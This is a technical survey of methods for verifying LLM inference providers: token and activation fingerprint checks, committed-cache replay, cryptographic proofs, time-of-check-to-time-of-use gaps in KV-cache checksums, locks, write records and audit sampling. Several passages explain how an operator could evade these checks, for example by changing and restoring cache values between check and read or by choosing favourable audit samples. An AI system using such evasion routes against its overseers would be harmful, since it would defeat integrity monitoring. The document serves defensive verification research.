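Under the first two assumptions, the company can detect an intruder or a rogue employee who controls only the inference machines, because the company runs the verification server and the gateway. A customer who distrusts the company gains nothing unless an independent party runs both the server and the gateway. That party would need the model's weights. Companies with secret models are unlikely to hand them over, though a TEE could keep the weights confidential.

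### Why honest runs differ

The verification server can't require identical answers, because honest runs of the same model don't always agree. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends partly on how many requests the GPU is processing at once, and it also varies between GPU models and software versions. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, other customers' tokens can affect which parts process a given token.

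These small errors matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with token sampling switched off, produced 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and compared the answers token by token. About 95 percent of the distinct answer beginnings had only one continuation. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, where no other traffic affected the batches, the figure was 99.8 percent.

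### Token-DiFR: comparing tokens under a shared seed

Token-DiFR, proposed by Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far a provider's tokens depart from those of a trusted copy of the model. It relies on how vLLM and many other programs sample tokens. For each possible next token, vLLM takes the model's score, adds a random number multiplied by the temperature (a setting that controls how varied the text is), and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can reproduce them. Only differences in the model's scores can then lead to a different token.

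Suppose the temperature is 1 and the verifier gets these totals:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| no | 1.50 | 0.58 | 2.08 |
| maybe | −3.00 | 0.20 | −2.80 |

The verifier would pick "yes". An honest provider's rounding errors might give scores of 1.99 for "yes" and 1.52 for "no", so that "no" wins by 2.10 to 2.09. Token-DiFR scores the provider's token by how far it trails the verifier's choice in the verifier's own totals, which is only 0.02 here. If the provider had returned "maybe", the gap would be 4.90. In general, if the verifier would pick t̂ and the provider returned t, the score is

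δ = (ℓ(t̂) + T·g(t̂)) − (ℓ(t) + T·g(t)),

where ℓ is the model's score, g the random number and T the temperature. Token-DiFR caps very large gaps, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

When the verifier knows the seed, more than 98 percent of tokens in the honest runs match exactly, and the rest usually have only two or three plausible alternatives. Without the seed, it could only check whether a token was reasonably likely, so a dishonest provider could choose freely among many likely tokens. The provider doesn't have to record anything inside the model or send extra data.

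Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models and about a million tokens per setting. They reliably detected 4-bit quantization of the weights within 300 tokens, and most other large faults within 100 to 500. Detecting a KV cache stored in an 8-bit format instead of bfloat16 typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With a fault this small, over 95 percent of the tokens often match those of the correct model, and a matching token provides no evidence of the fault.

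The smallest faults are harder to find when the provider may use several kinds of hardware. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, honest runs on two GPU types differed so much that the standard version of the test missed an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. It reliably detected the increase when the provider and verifier used the same GPU type and software. Combining the scores in other ways also helped.

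Someone must also decide which differences count as honest. The same model running on Hugging Face software differed from the vLLM reference about as much as the version with the 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face version from their main honest sample because including it would have hidden the cache fault. But they also suggest that a verifier could use an 8-bit cache to define the acceptable amount of noise. That verifier would, by design, ignore cache changes of that size.

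### False alarms

The two papers count false alarms differently. Karvonen and colleagues classify batches of tokens and evaluate their method at a 1 percent false-positive rate, which their abstract doesn't mention. At that rate, an auditor who tested one batch a day would wrongly flag an honest provider about once every 100 days.

Rinberg and colleagues classify each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous. A token is safe if its estimated likelihood under the shared seed is high enough. Otherwise, it is suspicious if it is among the model's few highest-scoring tokens and dangerous if it isn't. They needed the second test because the likelihood estimate gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

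On that model, the check cuts the amount of data an intruder could hide without being detected by more than 99.5 percent. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of answers a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This is an upper limit on the speed of the theft, since it assumes the intruder can make full use of every token the verifier would accept. However, the researchers tested ordinary prompts, and they note that an intruder might find prompts that allow more data to be hidden.

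The abstract gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 10⁻², or one in 100, but the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. The paper's graphs show the rate as a percentage of tokens, which suggests the lower figure is right. For 500-token answers, the higher rate would mean about five false alarms per answer, and the lower rate about one in every 20 answers. Either way, a provider can't treat a single flagged token as proof of an attack. It has to combine evidence from a customer, a machine or a period of time, and Rinberg and colleagues let the provider's security team choose which.

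### What the tokens reveal about the cache

A verifier that replays the tokens computes new keys and values from the text and the trusted weights during its prefill pass. It has no access to the provider's KV cache, so it doesn't inherit errors from it. In the earlier example with the halved value, the verifier computes the correct scores of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", which puts the provider's "no" 0.2 below "yes".

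The same property limits what the verifier can detect. If the altered cache leads to the same tokens, the verifier has nothing to detect. If it changes one token, the verifier includes that token in the context for the rest of the answer, and the provider's later tokens may all match again. In that case, the only evidence is one gap of 0.2 in an answer of perhaps 300 tokens, and an honest answer of that length can contain up to six mismatches.

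Tampering and ordinary batch variation can therefore look alike. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's MMLU-Pro test, regrouping requests into different batches turned about 40 percent as many correct answers into wrong ones as flipping a bit did, so an auditor can't infer tampering from one wrong answer. Detecting an 8-bit cache takes thousands of tokens, even though it changes almost every stored number. A flipped bit changes only one number, so detecting it would probably take more tokens, unless it produced a very unlikely one.

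A damaged prefix block affects every request that reads it, however, so an auditor can accumulate evidence by combining the answers to those requests. Grouping tokens by shared system prompt should reveal a damaged block much sooner than averaging over the whole service, though neither paper tests this.

Records from inside the model are more sensitive. Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's internal numbers for some of the tokens. The provider and the verifier each multiply their numbers by the same random matrix, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between different results. This method detected the 8-bit cache from about four tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and up to 20 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

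But a provider can generate an answer by any means, then run the correct model once over the finished text and send valid fingerprints from that run. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the financial reason to use a cheaper model, because the provider has to run the correct one anyway. The extra prefill pass doesn't deter an attacker who tampers with the cache to change what the model tells its users, since it is little extra work for them. Token-DiFR can still detect the changed tokens, so a verifier should use it alongside the fingerprints.

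### CommitLLM: replaying attention from a committed cache

In LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, the provider returns each answer with a short receipt that commits the provider to the prompt, the settings, the random numbers for token sampling, the internal results and the KV cache. If the client challenges the answer, the provider reveals the data for the requested tokens and layers, and the client checks it on an ordinary processor.

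CommitLLM works only for models with public weights, because the client needs them to prepare the checks. As in Slalom, the client checks the large matrix products with secret random vectors. These products must match exactly, because the tested models store weights and internal results as 8-bit integers. The client also recomputes attention from the committed keys and values. It accepts an approximate match there because the GPU computes attention in 16-bit floating-point numbers.

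This approximate check can detect an altered cache value only when it differs from the value the provider committed to. If the provider commits to the original value (1, 0) but the GPU uses the altered value (0.5, 0), the client's attention result differs from the committed one. If the provider commits to the altered value instead, the client repeats the calculation with that value and gets the same wrong result. To detect this, the client has to confirm that the correct weights produce the committed value from the earlier token. A routine audit does this for only a sample of the earlier tokens, so it misses altered entries elsewhere. A deep audit checks every earlier token, but the provider then has to reveal the entire stored context.

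The approximate match also leaves some room for tampering. In honest runs with more than 1,000 tokens of context, the largest mismatch in an attention result was 8 steps on the 8-bit scale for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. More than 99.8 percent of the numbers were within one step. A client that never rejects an honest provider therefore has to accept an occasional difference of nine steps out of about 250. Unlike AFTUNE's developers, LambdaClass doesn't report whether an attacker could use its tolerance to change an answer.

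The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed CommitLLM with LambdaClass, reports that recording slows generation by 12 to 14 percent and that a routine check of ten layers of Llama-3.1-70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token. A full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. The total slowdown is larger than 12 to 14 percent because that figure excludes building the commitment after the answer is complete. According to LambdaClass, this step takes longer than the recording and currently holds up the server, although it could run in the background. The provider also has to keep the recorded data for as long as clients may ask for an audit.

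### Cryptographic proofs

All the methods so far need either trusted hardware or a verifier with access to the weights. A zero-knowledge proof needs neither. It is a piece of data that lets whoever checks it confirm that a computation followed certain rules, without learning the secret inputs. The provider could keep its weights and hidden prompts private, and the client wouldn't have to trust a chipmaker, an auditor or the provider's machines. The client would still have to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof.

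Until recently, proving a model's computation was far too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Most such systems also prove a whole-number version of the model. The real model uses floating-point numbers and can give a different answer, so even an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof. Newer systems reduce the work by proving that a finished answer is correct instead of reproducing its generation step by step. They have done this for complete small models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 3. Like a replay from tokens, such a proof doesn't involve the cache that the GPU used.

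*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines proofs with recording. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and token-sampling rule. It then serves requests with its usual software, which saves intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program commits to these results and proves that a random sample of the steps was correct. For each sampled step, the program starts from the recorded inputs and allows only the rounding error that step can cause, so errors don't build up from layer to layer as they do in AFTUNE.

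Song's measurements show how much this helps. In one test, a small model ran with 8-bit weights but was presented as using bfloat16. When the verifier checked each matrix product separately, every product with 8-bit weights failed, and these made up 68 percent of the computation. The share that failed fell to 3.3 percent when the verifier compared results only at layer boundaries. This supports the concern about AFTUNE's tolerance at bfloat16, although the two systems set their tolerances differently.

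Tight tolerances can also cause an honest provider's work to fail the check. None of 392,928 honest steps from two small models failed under one set of software settings, but under the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 results from certain prefill steps were outside the allowed range, some by a factor of 31. PyTorch had rounded intermediate sums more coarsely than the provider's commitment allowed. A provider therefore needs to know exactly how its software rounds before it promises proofs.

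Proofs are still slow to produce, even for tiny models. For Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, Song needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to set up the commitment and another 65 minutes to prove one answer with 152 tokens of text in total. The proof was 150 MB, and an ordinary processor checked it in 12 seconds. A newer version produced an 8 MB proof in 450 seconds on a larger GPU, but it sampled about half as many steps and offered a weaker guarantee. The argument that this version protects the provider's secrets is also incomplete.

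Much of the difficulty comes from the KV cache. To prove an attention step correct, the program has to include the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Song estimates that a proof for a context of 32,768 tokens would have needed about four trillion numbers under the original design, even for this small model. A new way of committing to the cache should reduce this to an estimated five to seven billion. For comparison, the 65-minute proof contained 5.25 billion.

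A valid proof does not guarantee that the provider did the advertised amount of work. At its default settings, FlashProve-Next accepts answers even when the provider skipped just under half of the computation.

The proof also doesn't identify the machine that produced the answer. Song describes it as showing that the provider holds a record of a computation that leads to this answer and follows the rules within the stated limits. If a damaged cache didn't change any tokens, or changed them only within the permitted range, the provider could run the correct model over the finished text and prove that run instead. The client would then have good evidence that the answer was acceptable, but none that the original cache was intact.

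## Whether the data checked is the data used

A proof or a replay can show that an answer was acceptable even if the cache behind it was damaged. To show that the cache was intact, a verifier must check the same numbers the GPU uses. But the check and the GPU's read happen at different times, and the numbers can change in between. Security researchers call this interval a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap.

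The problem also arises in the remote attestation of small devices, where a verifier asks a sensor or controller for a hash of its memory. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes attackers who change a program after the device loads it but before the device runs it. The paper gives a fresh random number in each request as the usual countermeasure, but this can't prevent a change to the memory after the device has hashed it.

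### From prefill to the answer

A shared cache block goes through six stages:

1. During prefill, the GPU computes the block's keys and values.
2. The verifier hashes them.
3. The block stays in GPU memory or moves to other storage.
4. A later request needs the block, and the verifier compares it with the hash.
5. The GPU reads the block.
6. The provider releases the answer.

In the earlier example, changing one stored number from 1 to 0.5 turned a "yes" into a "no". The table shows how the effect of such a change depends on when it happens. It assumes that nobody tampers with the hash itself.

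| When the number changes | Effect on answers | Result of comparing hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first hash | All later answers that use the block start from the wrong number | Match, because the hash includes the wrong number |
| Between the first hash and the check | None, because the serving process discards the block | Mismatch |
| Between the check and the GPU's last read | Answers in progress may change | Match now, and a mismatch at the next check unless someone has restored the number |
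| Between the GPU's last read and the release | None on this answer | Mismatch at the next check |

A number that is already wrong when it is first hashed is the hardest to find, because it will match in every later comparison. AFTUNE has a similar problem. Jin and colleagues note that if a tampered group of layers escapes the audit, its committed output becomes the trusted starting point for checking the next group. To find such an error, a verifier has to recompute the numbers from the prompt and the weights. Yamamoto and Matsuura mention a cruder option, recomputing every shared block after a fixed time. This limits the damage without any checking, but the provider has to repeat the prefill work.

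While a block is in storage, the operator can also replace both the block and its hash with old ones, such as those from an earlier version of the model. The old block matches its old hash, so the check passes. A hash tree prevents this if its root stays in protected memory, because the old block doesn't match the current root. The tree for a cache of 2,048 blocks has 11 levels above the blocks' own hashes, so adding or replacing a block requires about a dozen new hashes.

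### Two openings in the vLLM checksum

Yamamoto and Matsuura acknowledge that their checksum for vLLM leaves two of these intervals open. One is between the check and the GPU's read. The code hashes a copy of the block in host memory, but the GPU reads the original from its own memory, so the check misses any bit flip in the original that occurs after the copy is made.

Yamamoto and Matsuura say this opening lasts one scheduling cycle, in which vLLM plans a step and the GPU runs it. At the 13.8 tokens per second in their speed test, a cycle takes about 0.07 seconds. The exposure is probably longer, because the code checks a block when a request hits it, normally at the start of the request, but the GPU reads the block again for every token of the answer. A flip halfway through can change the rest of the answer. For the test's 128-token answers, the exposure would be about nine seconds.

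The other opening for tampering exists because vLLM lists a new block as reusable before the checksum code can hash it. If another request hits the block before then, the code has no hash to compare, so the request uses the block unchecked.

If a bit flips during this interval, the code hashes the damaged block and every later check passes. In the earlier example of 10,000 MMLU-Pro requests, the checksum would not prevent any of the 380 wrong answers if the flip came before the first hash. Recomputing a damaged block carries the same risk, since the new block is also unprotected until its first hash.

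### Random faults and known schedules

Neither opening matters much for random memory faults, because they are rare and a fault in a finished block affects only the requests in progress. The next request to hit the block triggers a check, which detects the damage.

A short window between checking data and using it gives less protection against software bugs than against faults that strike at any time, because the timing of a bug's writes is less random. Cheong and colleagues describe a vLLM bug involving padding, the empty rows that fill a batch of GPU work to a fixed size. The padding rows kept outdated addresses, so writes for those rows went to blocks that belonged to live requests. These writes happen while the GPU is working, after the scheduler has made its checks.

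An operator who knows the schedule can use the window every time. They wait for the check, write the wrong number, let the GPU read it and restore the original before the next request arrives, so every comparison finds a match. Yamamoto and Matsuura's guarantee that a flip affects at most one batch applies to each flip separately. An operator can tamper with every batch, so the number of wrong answers again grows with the number of requests. Shortening the window doesn't help much, because the operator can pause the serving process between the check and the read.

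Malware on small devices exploits known schedules in a similar way. *SMARM+* (2026) describes malware that interrupts the hashing after each block of memory, learns how many blocks the device has hashed so far, and moves to a different block. If it knows the order, it can simply move to a block that the device has already hashed. The defence is to hash the blocks in a secret random order. Malware that jumps to a random block after each step then escapes a full pass over n blocks with probability

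(1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is about 37 percent when n is large. The chance of escaping ten passes is about 1 in 22,000.

A secret order wouldn't fix the vLLM checksum. It helps against malware because the malware has to be somewhere in memory during the pass, but an operator who has changed a number can restore the original before the pass begins.

### The time needed for a full check

Checking more often would leave the operator less time between checks, but every check has to cover the whole context. For Qwen3-8B, a 32,768-token context has 2,048 blocks of 2.25 MiB each, or 4.5 GiB (about 4.8 GB) in total. Copying the cache once takes about 0.3 seconds at the 15 GB per second that Chen and colleagues measured between a GPU and the host's shared memory.

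| When the verifier checks the cache, for an answer of 500 tokens | Data copied | Time for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the first token | 4.8 GB | 0.3 seconds |
| Before the first token and after the last | 9.7 GB | 0.6 seconds |
| Before every token | 2,400 GB | 2.7 minutes |

Hashing takes additional time. A GPU with a memory bandwidth of 4 TB per second, by contrast, can read the same cache in 1.2 milliseconds. A check from outside the GPU can be fast enough to run once per request, but not at every step. Even once per request may be too often on a busy server. Ten such requests per second would require copying 48 GB per second, about three times what the connection can carry.

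If the verifier also makes its full pass in the order of the prompt, the first block will have been open to tampering for 0.3 seconds by the time the last check ends. An operator who knows the order can change the first block during that time.

### Copying a block before checking it

The verifier can ensure that the model uses the data it checked by first copying the block into memory that the operator can't write to, then checking the copy and letting the model use only that copy. If software in a confidential VM instead checks a block in a staging buffer that the operator can access, and then reads the buffer again to load the block, the operator can swap the block between the two reads. When the software copies the block once and checks the copy, later changes to the buffer have no effect. The check also catches a change made during copying, because a mixture of old and new data won't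 match the hash. VeriAttn's TEE likewise copies the GPU's results into protected memory before checking them.

In 2018, Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, in *Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security*, tested copying on a small circuit board and found that it added about 8 percent to the hashing time. But in their main version, the device keeps using the original memory, so the hash doesn't cover changes made after the copying. They also describe a variant that writes the copy back over the original after the check.

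The protected copy of a KV cache has to be in memory that the GPU reads during attention. On an ordinary server, the operator can write to GPU memory, so a block is exposed again as soon as it reaches the GPU. Copying therefore works best with a GPU in confidential mode, which blocks the operator's writes. The remaining risks are physical attacks and flaws in the attested software.

### Checking inside the GPU operation

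The GPU operation that reads the cache can also do the check. KVGuard already does this for permissions. Cheong and colleagues add code to the GPU's attention routines that looks up whether the request may use the block and whether the entry has been written, then reads the entry in the next line.

The serving process never reuses a request number, and KVGuard relies on this. When a block passes to a new request, KVGuard deletes the old request's permission, so an operation that still refers to the old request fails the check. KVGuard applies the same rules to blocks that move between machines. A transfer that delivers only part of a block ends the same way as a complete one, so the receiver can't tell them apart. The sender therefore reports how many entries it wrote, and KVGuard treats the rest as unwritten.

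To find a flipped bit, the GPU would also have to hash the numbers. Yamamoto and Matsuura expect hashing on the GPU to narrow both openings in their checksum. The later opening still remains for a short time if the GPU hashes a block in its main memory and then reads the block again for attention. To close it, the GPU has to load the numbers into the small memory on the chip, hash them there and use that same copy for attention.

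Neither group has built this, but the sizes look manageable. For Qwen3-8B, the keys and values of one head in one layer take up 8 KiB per block, which should fit in on-chip memory. Each block would need 288 hashes, one for each of the 8 heads in each of the 36 layers. Together these take up 9 KiB, or 0.4 percent of the block. The difficulty is speed, because the GPU would have to hash the entire context for every new token at nearly the rate at which it reads memory.

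With ordinary chat prompts, KVGuard made a 1-billion-parameter model in vLLM take 1.8 to 3.7 times as long per token. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to the CPU's record-keeping before each step. Content hashing would put the load on the GPU instead, so these measurements don't show how much it would slow the GPU.

### Locking memory until the GPU has read it

If nobody can write to a block between the check and the read, the verifier doesn't need a copy. Carpent and colleagues compare several ways of making memory read-only while a device hashes it.

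| Lock | What it covers | Period for which the hash describes the whole memory |
|---|---|---|
| All-Lock | All memory, until the hashing ends | From the start to the end of the hashing |
| Dec-Lock | All memory at first, with each block free once the device has hashed it | Only the moment when the hashing starts |
| Inc-Lock | Each block from its own hashing until the end | Only the moment when the hashing ends |
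| All-Lock-Ext | All memory, until an explicit release | From the start of the hashing to the release |
| Inc-Lock-Ext | Each block from its own hashing until an explicit release | From the end of the hashing to the release |

Only the last two help with a KV cache, since the others end before the GPU starts reading. Inc-Lock-Ext is enough if it holds its locks until after the GPU's last read. Other software can still write to a block until the verifier reaches it, but any harmful write before then causes a mismatch.

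Locks create a conflict when another program needs to write to a locked block. The verifier can abandon the check, stop the program, make it wait, or copy the block before letting the program write to the original. On a device such as a fire alarm, each option could delay an urgent task. Finished prefix blocks are easier to lock because vLLM never rewrites them and only has to wait for the lock to be released before reusing their space. The block that holds the newest tokens has to stay writable.

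The layout of the cache may cause more trouble. vLLM stores keys and values separately for each layer, so one Qwen3-8B block consists of 72 pieces of 32 KiB each. Hardware protects memory in whole pages. If the pages are 2 MiB, each contains pieces of 64 different blocks, and locking one block also locks parts of the other 63. Some of those blocks may belong to answers the model is still generating. Smaller pages reduce this problem but take longer to lock. Carpent and colleagues found that locking took noticeable time with 4 KB pages and almost none with 1 MB pages.

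A lock also can't be trusted more than the software that sets it. Carpent and colleagues used seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it isolates programs from each other. But on an ordinary LLM server, the operator controls the GPU driver and can remove the lock. A lock also blocks only writes, so it doesn't stop Rowhammer, which flips bits in a row of memory without writing to it.

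### RATA: recording the last write

Hardware can record writes instead of preventing them. If the record shows no write to a block from the start of the check until the GPU finishes reading it, the GPU used the data that the verifier checked. This method also catches an operator who changes a number and then restores it, because doing so takes two writes.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) presents such a record for small microcontrollers. The system, RATA, protects against malware that infects a device, does its work and erases itself before the next attestation. Attesting more often is a poor defence because hashing 4 KB of program memory takes one of these devices 3.6 million processor cycles, about half a second. If malware can finish its work in one million cycles, the device would have to start each check within one million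 cycles of finishing the last, leaving less than 22 percent of its time for its actual job.

RATA adds a small circuit that observes the processor's write signals, as well as those of the controller that moves data without the processor. The version with a clock works as follows:

1. Whenever anything writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time in a reserved field.
2. If any software tries to write to this field, the device resets.
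3. The verifier sends a random challenge.
4. The device computes a keyed hash over the program memory, including the field, with a key derived from the challenge. It returns the hash and the stored time.
5. The verifier checks that the hash fits the expected program and that the stored time is earlier than t₀, the start of the period it wants to know about.

Many small devices have no reliable clock, so a second version stores the verifier's challenges instead of times. Suppose the field contains 17, the challenge from noon. At one o'clock, the verifier sends the challenge 58. If nothing has written to program memory since noon, the field still contains 17. If malware was installed and then erased, the circuit replaces 17 with 58 before the device computes the hash, and the verifier detects the change. The device must confirm that each request comes from the verifier, because malware could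 otherwise send itself the old challenge 17 and restore the field.

A single "changed" bit wouldn't be enough. It has only two values, so it soon returns to an earlier one, and the verifier can't tell whether the device has changed in the meantime. For the same reason, challenges must not repeat.

The security proof starts from a game in which the verifier picks a time t₀ and the attacker then controls all the device's software. Later the attacker receives a fresh challenge. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts its response even though the program memory differed from the expected program at some moment after t₀.

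The argument for the version with a clock is roughly as follows. An accepted response contains a valid keyed hash of the expected program and a stored time before t₀. If something wrote to the memory after t₀, the circuit stored a later time, so the device's stored time doesn't match the one in the response. If nothing wrote to it, the wrong program must still be there. Either way, the attacker has produced a valid hash for contents that the device didn't hold. Anyone who could beat RATA could therefore also beat VRASED, the earlier attestation system it builds on, and VRASED's own proof shows that an attacker has only a negligible chance of doing so.

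The proof assumes that the circuit behaves as described. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, to confirm that it follows the stated rules. The circuit increases the size of the microcontroller's logic by less than 5 percent and doesn't slow down attestation. It can save time when the program hasn't changed since the last full check, because the device then hashes only the 32-byte field, which is about ten times faster than hashing 4 KB.

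RATA would need changes to work on GPUs. Program memory rarely changes, but a KV cache grows with every token, so a single last-modified time for the whole cache would always be recent. A GPU would need to record a separate time for each block. At 8 bytes per block, the records for 32,768 tokens would take only 16 KiB, but the GPU's memory hardware would have to update them and keep the operator from changing them. The verifier would also have to read each block's record after the GPU reads the block and before the provider releases the answer.

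De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude attackers who alter the hardware or induce faults in it. A Rowhammer flip produces no write signal at the affected address, so the write record wouldn't show it. A hash would reveal the flip only if the flip happened before the hashing. A GPU that uses write records would therefore need error-correcting memory or another defence against flips.

### Checking the result before releasing the answer

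The verifier can also check the GPU's results instead of its memory. VeriAttn does this using its trusted copy of the cache. The timing of a change then makes no difference, because the wrong result remains even if the operator later restores the original number. A later replay from the prompt has the same advantage and can also find numbers that were wrong before the first hash.

These methods detect tampering only through its effects, so they miss changes whose effects are within the tolerance for rounding errors. They also protect the client only if the check finishes before the client acts on the answer. VeriAttn checks each result before the model uses it. A replay happens later, so someone outside the operator's control has to hold the answer back until the check is complete.

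In Jin and colleagues' tests of AFTUNE, the models took less than 0.4 seconds to process a request, and the TEE took 6 to 27 seconds to check it. Holding every answer until the check finished would make a chat service very slow and prevent it from showing each word as the model writes it. A client might accept the delay for a large payment or a change to important software, where an error would do more harm than the wait.

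A second comparison of the cache with its hash would reveal a change only if the operator hasn't already undone it. Holding the answer until that comparison succeeds is therefore not enough. The later check has to examine either the result or a protected record of writes.

### The four placements compared

The table compares the four places where a verifier can run, listing the intervals each design closes and the assumptions it still needs.

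| Verifier | Intervals closed | Cost | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum in the serving process (Yamamoto and Matsuura) | From the first hash to the check at a cache hit | About 0.3 seconds of copying per 32,768 reused tokens on a server with a separate GPU, plus hashing | The operator is honest, and nothing changes a block before its first hash or between the check and the GPU's last read |
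| TEE beside the GPU (Chen and colleagues) | From the storing of keys and values in the TEE to the use of the attention result | A full second copy of the cache, and probably much lower speed than an unprotected GPU | The keys and values were correct when the TEE stored them, the TEE's random vectors stay secret, and errors within the tolerance are harmless |
| Whole serving stack on attested hardware | All intervals in GPU memory, as far as the operator's own writes are concerned; storage outside it if the software checks a tag on a protected copy | 3 to 15 percent lower throughput in the H100 test by Cai and colleagues, plus slower transfers | The hardware withstands physical attacks, and the attested software has no flaw that lets someone corrupt the cache from inside |
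| Later replay in a TEE (Jin and colleagues) | All intervals, for the parts that the verifier replays, if the client waits for the verdict | 4 to 15 percent more time for inference, and 6 to 27 seconds for a check | The replay covers the affected layers and tokens, the operator can't predict which parts it covers, and the error exceeds the tolerance |

The slower transfers in the third row depend on how data reaches the GPU. Chen and colleagues cite measurements on Intel's confidential VMs in which transfers through staging buffers ran at 50 to 75 percent of the speed of direct ones. This slowdown could matter more than the loss of throughput during generation for a provider that often moves cache blocks between the GPU and other storage.

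Attested hardware keeps the operator from changing a block between the check and the read, and a later replay can find a block that a software bug filled with wrong numbers before the first hash. A provider that already runs attested machines could replay a small share of its requests to look for such bugs. The client would then rely less on the software being bug-free, without having to wait for a replay of every answer.

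## Whether the operator can predict what will be audited

Replaying a small sample of the work reveals tampering only if the sample includes a part the operator tampered with. Counting the possible samples gives the probability of this, as long as the operator doesn't know the sample in advance and can't influence it. An operator who can do either can reduce that probability to almost zero.

### The chance of missing every bad item

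Suppose a record consists of M items, such as groups of layers or cache blocks, and b of them are bad. The verifier picks s different items at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, there are C(M, s) possible samples, all equally likely. A sample that misses every bad item consists entirely of the M − b good ones, and there are C(M − b, s) such samples. The probability of missing every bad item is therefore

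C(M − b, s) / C(M, s) = (M − b)/M × (M − b − 1)/(M − 1) × … × (M − b − s + 1)/(M − s + 1).

The right-hand side describes the same draw one item at a time. With ten items, two of them bad, and a sample of three, the chance of missing both bad items is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 0.47, so the sample includes a bad item about 53 percent of the time.

Jin and colleagues give the example of a record with 1,000 blocks, 100 of which an attacker has corrupted. If a client checks 1 percent of the blocks, the chance that all ten are clean is the product of the fractions from 900/1,000 down to 891/991. That is 0.347, so ten checks expose the attack about 65 percent of the time. Such a small sample works because the tampering is widespread. If only one block is corrupted, the chance of missing it is 1 − s/M, and ten checks find it 1 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues expect a sensible attacker to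 tamper with as few blocks as possible.

*Seal, Then Sample* includes a case close to this extreme. It presents a system called Sampled Layerwise Proofs (SLP), in which the operator divides a model into chunks, commits to the numbers that pass between them, and then produces cryptographic proofs for some of the chunks. Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 163 chunks. SLP always proves the two that touch the prompt and the answer. In the test it also proved three of the other 161, which exposes a single bad chunk among them with probability 3/161, or 1.86 percent. After k independent audits, the chance of having exposed it at least once is

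1 − (1 − 3/161)ᵏ,

which reaches 50 percent after 37 audits and 95 percent after 160.

| Items | Bad items | Sample | Chance of exposure in one audit | Independent audits needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 65% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1% | 299 |
| 161 | 1 | 3 | 1.9% | 160 |
| 161 | 1 | 20 | 12.4% | 23 |
| 161 | 8 | 20 | 66% | 3 |

The last column applies only if the same corruption is present in every audit and each audit draws a new sample. An operator who tampers with a single request faces one draw. SLP can pack several requests into one proof to save time. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, one proof for twelve requests took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. But the twelve requests share one sample, so they count as one audit.

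Checking more chunks per audit can take less time than running more audits. In the 70-billion-parameter test, running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proofs require took 13.5 hours, while the commitments and proofs took 21 minutes. At that speed, 160 audits would take three months. With 20 chunks per audit, 23 audits would be enough. Running the model would still take 13.5 hours per request, but nobody has measured how long the larger proofs would take.

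An auditor can also sample whole requests. *IMMACULATE* considers a provider that cheats on 10 percent of its requests and a check that recognises only 1 percent of the bad answers. Each audited request then exposes the provider with probability 0.001, so about 3,000 audits have a 95 percent chance of catching it. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves, so a large service needs to audit only a small share of them. But the calculation assumes that honest answers never fail the check. To allow for false alarms, the paper's daily rule rejects a provider only after four failures in 3,000 audits. By the paper's estimate, this rule catches the same provider on at least 30 percent of days, so detection takes days or weeks instead of one day.

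Even a small chance of exposure can deter a provider if the penalty is large enough. If the chance is 3/161, a provider that cares only about money will be deterred only if it expects a penalty of at least 54 times what it gains by cheating. That multiple rises to 537 if the auditor checks only one request in ten.

### Commit, register, then draw

All these probabilities assume that the operator fixes the record before learning the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* sets out an order of events that ensures this:

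1. The auditor gives the request an identifier tied to the model, the prompt, the answer and the rule for choosing the sample.
2. The operator commits to the whole record.
3. A service that the operator doesn't control registers this commitment and refuses any other for the same identifier.
4. The auditor reveals the challenge.
5. The operator and the auditor each compute the sample from the registered commitment, the challenge and the rule. The operator supplies proofs for exactly these chunks.

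Without the third step, the operator could prepare 100 records, commit to all of them, wait for the challenge and submit the one with the most convenient sample. The operator could also pick a convenient sample if it were allowed to use a new identifier after a failed attempt, or to choose among several past random values. Each request must therefore be limited to one commitment, however often the operator resubmits it.

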